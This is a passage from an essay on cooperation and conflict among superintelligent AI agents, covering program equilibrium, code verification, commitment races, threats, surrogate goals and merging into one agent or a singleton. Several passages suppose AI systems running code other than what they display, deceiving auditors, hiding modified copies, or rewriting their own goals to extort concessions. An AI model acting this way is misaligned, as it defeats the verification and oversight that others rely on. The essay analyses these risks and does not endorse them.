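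In the disarmament game, each side can guarantee itself 1 by arming. The theorem therefore allows both sides to get 3 or both to get 1. It also allows a coin toss between mutual disarmament and disarmament by A alone, with average payoffs of 1.5 for A and 4 for B. Conditional commitments could thus secure peace without a hierarchy of command, but the peace might be very unequal. Agents with different equilibria in mind could also bind themselves to demands that can't all be met.

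Agents might also fail to find a good equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues tested this by simulating populations of eight kinds of program, in which the kinds that scored above average became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. With ten kinds, 97.5 percent of populations did. The result is encouraging, but the researchers chose the programs, and several were conditional cooperators.

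*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studied agents that learn by small adjustments instead of proving theorems. Each agent has a number that makes it more or less cooperative, and its behaviour also responds to the other agent's number. The coupling is the strength of this response relative to the agent's response to its own number. Suppose both agents in the disarmament game start by disarming half the time. A small increase in an agent's own chance of disarming lowers its payoff by 1.5 per unit, while an increase in the other's chance raises it by 3.5 per unit. A selfish agent will therefore learn to be more cooperative if the coupling is above 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, and less cooperative if it is below. When the agents also had to learn the coupling, starting from zero, they did not reliably discover it. Selfish learners may therefore need a designer, or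 considerable foresight, to develop the coupling in the first place.

### Revealing secrets on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton apply the same ability to private information. In their example, a strong country turns away inspectors because they would also discover its weak point. Each country could instead submit a program that reveals its secrets only to a program that will accept the agreed division of territory and leave the weak point alone. It would punish any other program and reveal nothing to it.

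This also makes the inspection deal workable. That deal failed because the proposer would break its promise to pay 0.75 once it had seen proof of the responder's strength. If the proposer's program fixes the payment at 0.75, and the responder's program reveals the responder's strength only to a program that does so, neither has to trust the other.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such agents. Any feasible result can be an equilibrium if each agent, given what it knows, expects to get at least as much as it would if the others punished it. This includes every efficient result, even in settings where Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that ordinary bargaining must sometimes fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders could lie, whereas DiGiovanni and Clifton's agents can withhold a fact but can't fake one, and the others punish an agent that withholds.

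The theorem is a benchmark for ideal cooperation because it assumes that agents can prove what they know and that their programs will do what they promise. Agents must also be able to keep their secrets from anyone who deviates, since the punishment may work only while the deviator remains uncertain.

### Is the code on display the code that runs?

The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a problem again if an agent can show one program and run another. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, gives the example of two robots that must each press one of two buttons. Each robot can read the other's code, but a program that outputs "cooperate" is little evidence of which button the other robot will press unless the reader can verify that the code controls that robot's finger.

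Cryptography offers part of a solution. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program has some property without revealing the program. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that such a proof applies to a fixed piece of code and doesn't show that the agent in the conversation is running it. Some chips have a protected area that can certify which code is running inside, although the certificate is of little use to someone who doesn't know what that code does. The survey describes a way to combine the certificate with an audit of the secret code. The audit includes a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the code, and anyone can check that the chip is running code with the same fingerprint.

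Most services that run language models lacked the hardware for this in early 2026, according to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026). The paper describes a software alternative in which each computation comes with a cryptographic proof that ties its output to a registered program. Superintelligent agents could presumably build either system. They might also be better at tampering with chips and deceiving auditors, and nobody knows whether higher intelligence would help verification or deception more.

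An agent may also be able to read another's code without understanding it. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their proof-seeking programs would do by proving theorems about them, because searching through every possible proof would take too long. And some facts may not have a short enough proof. Suppose a program arms only if its own search shows that it faces one particular rival, and otherwise disarms. To cooperate with it, a proof-seeking program must first prove that this search will fail. Whether such a proof fits within the maximum length depends on an open problem in logic.

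In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless in practice to verify an arbitrary program written by an adversary. Glass cites a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top three finishers did not use it and played at random.

Simulating the other program and copying its choice takes less computation. Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, but Caspar Oesterheld showed in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) that a program can avoid this by disarming at once with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two copies of this program meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average, and the decision to disarm is copied back up the chain. A program that always arms would find this one disarmed 5 percent of the time and average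 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

Superintelligent agents could make binding promises without understanding each other's whole minds. They could jointly write a treaty program that is short and simple enough to verify, then give it control of whatever they are dividing. The hard part would then be checking that neither side had kept another way to take it.

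### How much must agents see?

Agents will often know only some things about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. They prove that transparency is useless if each player can make any deviation undetected, by swapping its program for one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. The possible results are then the same as those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both sides arm. For example, a record of how a program behaved in tests provides no security if the program can tell a test from the real thing.

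They found sharp thresholds between this extreme and full transparency. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes, from 0 to 1. They also varied the programs' caution. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it is at least 80 percent sure that it faces a program it would cooperate with under full transparency.

When the programs at this level received signals about each other's behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation, or 0.07 if the signals came from the text of the code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

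These numbers come from the same eight programs and depend on an assumption about the open problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but not through a single threshold. The link between caution and transparency is probably more general than the numbers. An agent that could lose everything by trusting the wrong program has reason to be very cautious, so agents may need the most transparency when the stakes are highest.

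### Outgrowing a promise

Even perfect knowledge of one program may not be enough to trust a superintelligence's promise, because the superintelligence could have many copies. It could hand over a genuine, peaceful copy for inspection and keep a modified one offline. It could also keep its own promise but build a successor that had never made it.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals would have to verify that the AI systems they knew about were unable or unwilling to do this, and that there were no others. To rule out secret data centres, they might have to track much of the country's computing power. Even a system that refused to attack anyone might invent something its owners could use as a weapon.

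Patell and Guest consider a system that extends its guarantee to successors by refusing to help build any system that won't make the same guarantee, including the part about successors. They expect this to be extremely difficult, since developers can't yet reliably control how even a single system behaves. It would also be dangerous, because the same technique could make bad goals permanent.

In the theory of program equilibrium, nobody can rewrite a program after submitting it. In the example of the two pies, the rising side's promise has to last until tomorrow, when that side will be far stronger. Patell and Guest explain why the usual ways of making promises believable would work badly here. A damaged reputation matters little to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Making a sacrifice today to show goodwill proves little, because an aggressive state has even more to gain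 than a peaceful one from avoiding attack while it grows. And a state that means well now may change its mind once it has the power to dominate.

They find more promise in escrow, where the rising side hands over assets that it will lose if it breaks its word. In the example, the rising side has promised to accept 0.30 tomorrow but could fight for 0.63, so it must stand to lose more than 0.33. The assets would have to be kept where it could not seize them even at its full strength. If that required a custodian stronger than both sides, peace would again depend on a power above them.

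But a promise can prevent war even if it isn't certain to be kept. Suppose the rising side promises the declining side all of today's pie and 0.80 of tomorrow's. If it breaks this promise, the declining side can still expect 0.27 from a war tomorrow. If the declining side thinks there is at least about a two-thirds chance that the promise will be kept, peace is worth more to it than the 1.62 it would expect from attacking today. Patell and Guest make a similar point about real rivals, who would also be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible and how long it would last.

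The two sides could also limit the shift in power. If the declining side's chance of winning tomorrow stayed above about 0.58, it would have no reason to attack today, even without any promise about how to divide tomorrow's pie. A limit on growth is also a promise, but the declining side can check it while it is still strong enough to respond, provided it finds any hidden computing power in time.

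## Who would decide how the gains are shared?

Even if superintelligent agents could make any promise binding, they would still have to choose which promise to make. Most disputes have many settlements that both sides prefer to a fight, and each side likes a different one best. By the commitment folk theorem, almost any of these settlements can be an equilibrium if agents can make conditional commitments, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one over another. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

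Economists have proposed several rules for dividing gains fairly, and these rules give different answers. Suppose A and B are dividing one unit of a resource, with x going to A and 1 − x to B, and neither gets anything unless they agree. B's utility is 1 − x, the same as its share, so B is risk-neutral. A's utility is √x, so each equal increase in its share adds less utility than the one before, and a quarter of the unit is worth half as much to A as the whole.

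| Rule | Condition | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total utility | √x + (1 − x) is as large as possible | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Nash's solution | √x × (1 − x) is as large as possible | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | each gets the same fraction of the most it could have got, so √x = 1 − x | 0.38 | 0.62 |

No calculation can show which rule is right. The first rule depends on comparing A's utility with B's, and utility has no natural scale. Doubling all of A's utilities wouldn't change any of A's choices, but the first rule would then give A the whole unit.

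The other two rules don't depend on the units, but they differ in whether an option that nobody takes can affect the result. Suppose A can use at most half of the resource. Nash's solution still gives A a third, on the principle that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the result. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution cuts A's share to 0.27, because the most A could get has fallen. More intelligent agents would understand both principles and could still prefer different ones.

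If A binds itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B binds itself to maximizing total utility, A demands 0.38 and B demands 0.75. The demands add up to 1.13, more than the 1 available, so the deal fails and both get nothing. Binding demands that are made separately and can't be satisfied together are called incompatible commitments.

Reading each other's code doesn't always prevent this, because each side has to write its program before it sees the other's. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each side expects the other to submit a flexible program that gives way to a stubborn one, both submit stubborn programs and they never meet.

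Each side in such a case has done its best given what it believed. In the division above, A could settle for 0.25, with a utility of 0.50, or insist on 0.38, with a utility of 0.62 if B gives way and 0 if B doesn't. Insisting is better for A if it thinks the chance that B will give way is above about 81 percent. B could settle for 0.62 or insist on 0.75, so its threshold is about 82 percent. The deal therefore fails when both are very confident that the other will give way. Greater intelligence should make such mistakes rarer, but agents that have never met may have little evidence about each other.

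### Why commit before thinking it through?

An agent can gain by committing first. If A learns that B has bound itself to taking 0.75, A does best to accept 0.25. A would have done better to bind itself to taking 0.38 before learning this, provided that B learned of A's commitment in time to give way. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this could push advanced AI systems to commit as early as possible.

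When two agents bargain, the outcome depends on what each knows when it commits, and the time of commitment is only a rough guide to that. An agent that works out the other's demand by reasoning alone is in the same position as one that has heard it. More thinking can therefore hurt an agent, because it may find a reason to give in. Both agents would be better off if both learned more before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little.

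Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than Nash's solution allows, and the other defines it by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war. If they were dividing the unit above, with A holding to Kalai-Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their demands would add up to only about 0.05 more than the unit.

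Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence might not see this coming in time, because it would face pressure to commit early, when it may be much less wise than it will later become. He does not claim that disaster is the default outcome. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing.

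*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist another agent's influence by not simulating it until after committing. A few days later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now defends the proposal only as a way to keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

### Threats and altered goals

The power to commit also makes threats possible. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $500 and leaving would cost him $400. If Alice can't commit to carrying out the threat, Bob can ignore it, because once he has refused she would rather keep her $100. If she can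 commit, he loses less by leaving.

An agent that always chooses the option that costs it less will attract threats like this. Bob could protect himself by committing never to give in, but only if Alice learns of it before she commits. If each commits without knowing about the other's commitment, she spends $100 and he loses $500. Neither loss would occur if they couldn't bind themselves.

A threat can work even if it isn't certain to be carried out. Schwarz and Sonin (2004) found that an aggressor has far more bargaining power if it can take visible steps that carry only some risk of war.

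Humans are bad at binding themselves to a course of action, which partly protects them from making foolish commitments. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. She couldn't have carried out the threat, but an AI system might be able to bind itself to something just as foolish by editing its own code.

A superintelligence might even change its own goals to get a larger share. An agent normally has reason to keep its goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an exception, when other agents can see an AI's goals and treat it differently because of them. Suppose two agents who can see each other's goals must split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has given itself an extreme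 aversion to receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both agents do this, they will get nothing.

An AI could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, but it would first need a definition of blackmail. Miller and colleagues point out that insisting on $80 seems close to blackmail, while asking for $50 seems reasonable, and a barista who won't hand over a coffee without payment is just trading. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, so the payoffs alone can't distinguish them. One possible test is whether the other side would want to do the harmful thing anyway. The barista would rather keep the coffee than give it away, whereas Alice has no use for the advertisements except to influence Bob. But two agents could easily disagree about what one of them would have wanted anyway.

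A series of goal changes can also go wrong even when each change is sensible. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and forms an alliance with one that wants only thumbtacks. To build trust, each adopts both goals equally. A third AI then threatens war unless they both come to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. They agree because, by their new goals, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of paperclips. The first AI now hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

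Reputation would restrain such agents less than it restrains people, because an AI that broke its word could later give itself an aversion to lying that others could see, and so be trusted again.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed a rule for agents that honestly disagree about fairness. An agent should accept a deal that is unfair to it only if the other side also gets less than its fair share.

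When there is a single offer, an agent can do this by refusing at random. Suppose A thinks B deserves 0.618, but B proposes to keep 0.75. If A accepts with probability 0.82, B can expect 0.82 × 0.75 = 0.615, slightly less than if it had offered what A considers fair. B therefore gains nothing by pretending to disagree about what is fair. If B sincerely disagrees, they still reach a deal 82 percent of the time, whereas two agents who each insisted on their own idea of fairness would never reach one. If B had asked for only 0.67, A could have accepted with probability 0.92, so a small disagreement is unlikely to prevent a deal.

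The rule needs an idea of a fair division, which Yudkowsky simply assumes. A must also know what the deal is worth to B and what B could get elsewhere. A's refusal must also be final. If B could repeat its offer once, and A again accepted with probability 0.82, B would get its deal about 97 percent of the time and have an expected payoff of 0.73. The rule is also much less attractive if a failed deal means war, because good incentives don't justify an 18 percent chance of war.

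A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that each side should decide only what the other gets. B would give A the 0.25 that B considers fair, and A would give B 0.62. The remaining 0.13 would go to waste, but both would do better than with random refusals. Other commenters objected that B could then threaten to lower its opinion of what A deserves, since B would lose nothing by doing so.

Agents could instead adapt to each other's norms. A might regard all three rules in the table as reasonable and follow whichever one B holds. But if B knows this, it will claim to hold the rule that gives A the least, as one commenter also objected. Another replied that some kinds of flexibility can't be exploited. For example, A could adapt only to norms that B held before it knew anything about A. But A would need reliable evidence of B's past, and B has a motive to forge it.

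### Making failure cheaper

Agents that can't agree on a fair division might still agree to make their disagreement less destructive. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played the original. An example is Powell's binding lottery for the shrine, which gives each side the same chance of winning it as a war would.

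*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works through a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can keep going or swerve.

| | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

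In the new game, the players first commit to act on the result in an agreed way, then write their choices on paper. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. In the other three cases, the second player makes a concession that it would never make without compensation. The concession is worth 8 to the first player and 0 to the second, and the first player gives part of the 8 to the second player.

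Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5. Each player therefore has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, so both should expect the new game to end as the old one would have. This means they can agree to switch even if each is sure the other would have backed down.

Such improvements don't always exist. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each of seven sizes. About 6 percent of the games had the kind of improvement that Oesterheld and Conitzer first studied. When the players could also pay each other, 46 percent had an improvement, but in most of those only one player could gain. Where several improvements exist, the players must also bargain over which one to choose, and payments tended to make that bargaining problem harder.

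A surrogate goal is an older and simpler form of the idea. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. For example, Bob gives his AI agent the extra goal of caring as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on hostile advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. Burning it would cost her the same as the advertisements, and the threat is just as likely to sway Bob's agent. If the threat fails and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

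Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give this goal to older language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using 101 threat scenarios. Instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Splitting the task into three prompts worked much better. The first had the model detect a threat to burn money, the second had it rewrite the threat as an ordinary one, and the third, which didn't mention surrogate goals, had it respond to the rewritten version. Retraining GPT-3.5 on examples worked about as well, but changed its behavior more when nobody was making a threat.

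Alice has to believe that Bob's agent has the new goal, and even then she has no reason to switch threats, since both work equally well. If Bob feels safer and tells his agent to refuse more often, Alice will do better with the original threat. The two threats may also be hard to match in more complex settings. Bob could answer hostile advertisements with friendly ones, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

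DiGiovanni and colleagues propose commitments that allow a second round of bargaining. Each program starts with its usual demand. If the demands clash, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and they choose one that appears in every set. The two AI assistants could then fall back on the third slot.

A deal is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. Under certain assumptions, an agent provably never expects to lose by accepting a fallback that gives each side the least it could get from any efficient deal. This fallback doesn't reward stubbornness, because the other side gets no more than it would from its worst efficient deal. The proof assumes that the agents can read each other's programs exactly and are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

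The guarantee can also be very weak. When two agents divide a single unit, each agent's worst efficient deal gives it nothing. The fallback would spare them the damage of a war, but it might still leave both without any of the unit.

### Would strangers agree on what is fair?

Agents would hardly need these remedies if they all arrived independently at the same idea of fairness. People often reach the same answer independently by choosing whatever stands out, such as an equal split of a sum of money. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a solution a focal point. Yudkowsky hopes for a "Galactic Schelling Point" that agents everywhere would have an incentive to respect. If most agents refuse unfair offers some of the time, an agent will do worse by asking for more than the common norm allows or by settling for less.

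This argument explains why a norm would last once it was common, but it works equally well for many norms. Mathematics is the same everywhere, so two distant civilizations might both discover Nash's solution, but they would probably also discover the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the equal split. The equal split would give A 0.50, more than any rule in the table. They would also need the same idea of who the parties are. If one civilization is a single mind and the other has a billion, an equal split between civilizations is extremely unequal between minds.

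Focal points work best when nobody minds which option everyone chooses. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this is true of the rule their programs use to choose from an overlap, much as it is of agreeing on a programming language. Focal points are less suited to settling A's share of the unit, because each side would like the other to find a different share obvious.

Agents that have dealt with one another for a long time are more likely to share a norm. A newcomer to such a community would have good reason to adopt its norm, since the members would otherwise refuse many of the newcomer's offers. Nobody would have to give the newcomer orders, but it would live on terms that the earlier members had chosen, perhaps to suit themselves.

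## Would merging into one agent end conflict?

Two agents that can't agree on how to divide something might avoid the problem by merging into one. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) reached this idea in *trade or merge?* by thinking about companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge, and both options have overhead costs. Trading partners have to haggle and enforce their contracts, and they miss some deals when one side knows something the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of this, but the new company depends on managers and staff with their own interests.

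Dai thought AIs could merge without this last problem, because they could build the manager themselves. They would create a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, then give it all their information and assets. Each founder would need to check the new agent only once, while it was being built, which Dai considered much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

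To merge, the two AIs could first agree on a design for the new agent and build it where both can watch. They could then transfer their resources to it a little at a time, so that neither risks much by going first, and finally shut down. They could reduce the risk further by programming the new agent so that if either AI fails to hand over its resources, the new agent acts exactly as the other AI would.

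Merging would solve the commitment problem in the example of the two pies, because there would no longer be a separate side that could grow stronger and break its promise. But each side would still have a reason to exaggerate its strength while they negotiated the merger, and either could hide a copy of itself.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. Dai noticed that this process might stop at two blocs, because there would be no third party left to check them.

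### What would the merged agent want?

If the founders agree on how likely each policy is to produce each result, they may want to build an agent whose policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no Pareto improvement on it is possible. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, any such policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where neither weight is negative.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a geometric proof. Each policy is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The agent can also pick between two policies at random, which adds every point on the straight line between them, so the points form a shape without dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it, and its slope gives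 the weights.

The theorem doesn't set the weights, so the founders must choose them, and equal weights can produce a very unequal division. Suppose A and B are dividing one unit of a resource, and the whole unit is worth 1.1 to A and 1 to B. If A's share is x, the equally weighted sum is 1.1x + (1 − x) = 1 + 0.1x, which is largest when A gets everything. Doubling B's utilities would be an equally valid choice of units, but then B would get everything. If the weights exactly cancel the difference, every division has the same total and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

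Weights can produce a real compromise when A's utility is √x, as in the earlier comparison of fairness rules, but each rule needs a different weight. If B's weight is 1, A gets a share of 0.25 with a weight of 1, the Nash share of 0.33 with a weight of 1.15, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 0.38 with a weight of 1.24. Founders who disagree about the shares will disagree about the weights for the same reasons, so choosing the weights is the same bargaining problem.

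Some bargains can't be expressed as a weighted sum. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60 percent turned into staples. Neither values a smaller share. Suppose a merged agent could succeed at paperclips with probability 0.95 and at staples with probability 0.90. It would maximise the sum by always making paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge.

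A fair coin would give the two AIs a 0.475 and a 0.45 chance of success, which both might prefer to a war. But an agent that maximised the sum would ignore the coin if it came up staples, because making paperclips would still be more likely to succeed. Dai inferred that two agents that are rational by standard decision theory might agree to merge only into one that isn't. They could avoid this by tossing the coin first and then building an agent that wants only the winner's product. Unlike the loser of Powell's lottery for the shrine, the losing AI couldn't go back to fighting, because it would have handed over its resources and shut down.

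### When the founders disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also requires the founders to share the same beliefs, and Dai's second example shows why this matters. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs a dollar, which would be worth 2 units of utility if spent on something else, and the contents are worth 3 to each AI. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. On its own, each would try its combination, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 0.45 and expect only 1.35, so it would leave the safe shut. The two AIs can foresee this and refuse to merge.

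Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out that founders like these should instead build an agent that judges how well an action serves each founder by that founder's own beliefs. As the agent makes observations, it should multiply each founder's weight by the probability that the founder's beliefs gave to those observations. Founders who predicted better therefore gain weight relative to the others.

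Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake that Alice and Bob haven't seen yet. Each values the whole cake at 30 and half of it at 20. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green. If their robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, although neither cares about the colour.

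A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet, because its choice doesn't depend on the cake's colour. It gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is more than two thirds of the total, gives it to Bob if her weight is less than a third, and splits it if her weight is in between. Under Critch's rule, weights that start equal become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour when the robot sees a red cake. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Bob.

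A merger of equals might therefore not stay equal for long. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and three independent events occur that Alice had each given a 90 percent chance and Bob 10 percent. Their weights would then be 729 to 1 in Alice's favor. Bob's values would count for almost nothing, although he gladly signed the agreement because he expected to be right. If the founders have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's sum. Superintelligent agents could bring their beliefs closer together by pooling their evidence, but they might still interpret it differently if they started from different assumptions.

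Critch wanted to make sharing a powerful AI system more attractive to rival nations than racing to build one. But Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if the parties are willing to uphold it after their bets have been settled. An AI that has merged completely no longer exists to object, but a nation that has lost most of its influence over a shared system could still use its army to challenge the contract.

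### Could real systems merge?

Current AI systems have no utility function that anyone could extract and add to another's. Whatever aims a language model has are spread through billions of learned numbers. Engineers can merge models by averaging these numbers, but this doesn't reliably produce an agent that pursues a negotiated compromise between the models' goals.

More advanced systems might not need explicit utility functions to merge, because they could negotiate over what a successor should do and train it together. If merging is a large advantage, systems whose goals are easy to understand may outcompete the rest, which would favour simple goals. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can state its terms more easily than one that cares about everything humans care about.

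AI systems may also get better at coordinating only gradually. The first to surpass humans in most fields might be only slightly better than humans at making deals, and might find that laws and trade are still the most efficient way to live with rivals. Many separate agents could then live under shared institutions for a long time before any of them could merge. They might still become a single agent eventually, but everyone else would have more warning.

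Tim Tyler, in *The Second Superintelligence*, doubts that there would be anyone to merge with. He expects the first superintelligence to spread everywhere before it faces a second, since any rival with different goals would be a potential threat. If two did arise at once, he thinks each would probably try to eclipse the other. A big enough lead would leave no one to merge with, but different goals are a weaker reason to expect a fight. The stronger agent could avoid a war by offering to give its rival's goals a small weight in a merger, provided the two could agree on how strong each was.

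Even agents with the same final goal can get in each other's way. The AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa explored this in a thought experiment about self-reproducing machines sent to make a distant planet habitable for humans. The machines all share this goal and never lie. But each has to work out smaller goals for its own surroundings, and these can clash, as when two machines need the same energy supply for different parts of the work.

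The machines could avoid such clashes if each knew and understood all the others' goals. Yamakawa gives three reasons why they might not: communication can fail or be delayed, machines with different designs and experience can interpret the same goal differently, and checking every machine's goals against all the others' takes a great deal of computation. Similar machines can more safely assume that they have similar goals, so they tend to form groups, which then compete for resources. A merged agent spread across several stars would face similar difficulties, because its parts would have to wait years for each other's replies.

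Yamakawa's remedy is a system for managing goals. When two machines clash, a third decides whose task matters more to the common goal, and both must obey. In an emergency, the system can suspend or shut down a machine. This would probably prevent many fights, but it works by giving some machines authority over others, at least case by case.

Yamakawa (2024), in *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, adds that all life on Earth multiplies and then competes for what it needs to survive, and that digital beings could avoid this cause of conflict. A digital society could store its members as data and run each one only when needed for the society's common goals, so no member would need to fight to stay active. This would remove one motive for conflict, but someone would have to decide who runs and who stays in storage, and few human rulers have had that much power over their subjects.

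### One agent or a community?

A civilization that merged into a single agent would have no wars or rulers, but only because it would have just one member. Merging would give up the hope that many different agents could live together as equals. The new agent would care about anyone outside the merger, including humans, only as far as at least one of the agents that formed it had cared about them.

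A less drastic possibility is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. It could be a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a democratic world republic with a huge variety of independent agents inside it. Bostrom also counts as singletons a set of values that everyone has come to share, and a moral code whose followers favour one another so strongly that everyone else has reason to join.

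Only some of these are hierarchies of command. A world republic is one, because its officials can give and enforce orders, even though citizens can vote the officials out. A machine that enforces a few background rules is also one, even if it otherwise leaves people alone and they rarely notice it. Shared values involve no command if everyone acts on them willingly. A moral code can also do without command if members enforce it by refusing to deal with violators. But if members disagree about what the code requires and need a judge whose rulings bind them all, they have created an office with power over the rest.

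The philosopher Immanuel Kant faced the same choice in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) and proposed ending all wars through a league of free states rather than a single world state. He argued that a state implies a superior who makes the laws and an inferior who obeys them, and that nations that joined into one state would no longer be separate nations. He also thought that laws lose their force as the territory they cover grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy.

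Superintelligence might remove the limit that Kant expected to bring the despotism down. A ruler with many loyal copies and constant surveillance could enforce its laws everywhere. Bostrom warns that a singleton might be perpetually stable, and that if it went bad, so would the whole civilization. When a country is badly run today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. People living under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies. A good singleton, however, might deliberately preserve a variety of societies.

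Kant's league had its own weakness, because no authority above its members would make them keep their word. Programs that can read and verify each other might be able to guarantee their commitments without such an authority.

Agents could also merge only in part, by building a joint agent to run whatever they would otherwise fight over. They would stay separate in everything else, keeping their own goals and most of their resources. But the joint agent would have to be able to keep control against any of the original agents that changed its mind, and it would have authority over them in whatever it ran.

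## Would abundance or shared values leave nothing to fight over?

Agents whose aims never clashed would not need bargains, binding promises or mergers. In *Of Justice*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume described two ways this could happen. In the first, nature gives everyone more than they could want, and nobody has to work for it. He argued that nobody in such a world would have thought of property, because anyone who lost something could reach out for another just as good. People already treat air this way. In the second, goods are as scarce as ever, but everyone cares about others as much as about themselves. These people would not need property or promises either, because each would already want to help the rest.

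In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) used the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions under which people need rules for sharing. These include moderate scarcity and limited concern for others. People who expect superintelligence to end conflict often expect it to remove one of these conditions, by making everyone rich or making everyone good.

Hume also described harsher conditions in which justice would lapse. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will keep them alive. And if humans lived among rational creatures too weak to resist or retaliate, kindness would give humans a reason to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain humans. Hume called this relationship "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other". Among superintelligent agents, humans might be the weaker creatures. However rich they were, they would then keep their possessions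 only as long as the agents allowed it.

### What would stay scarce?

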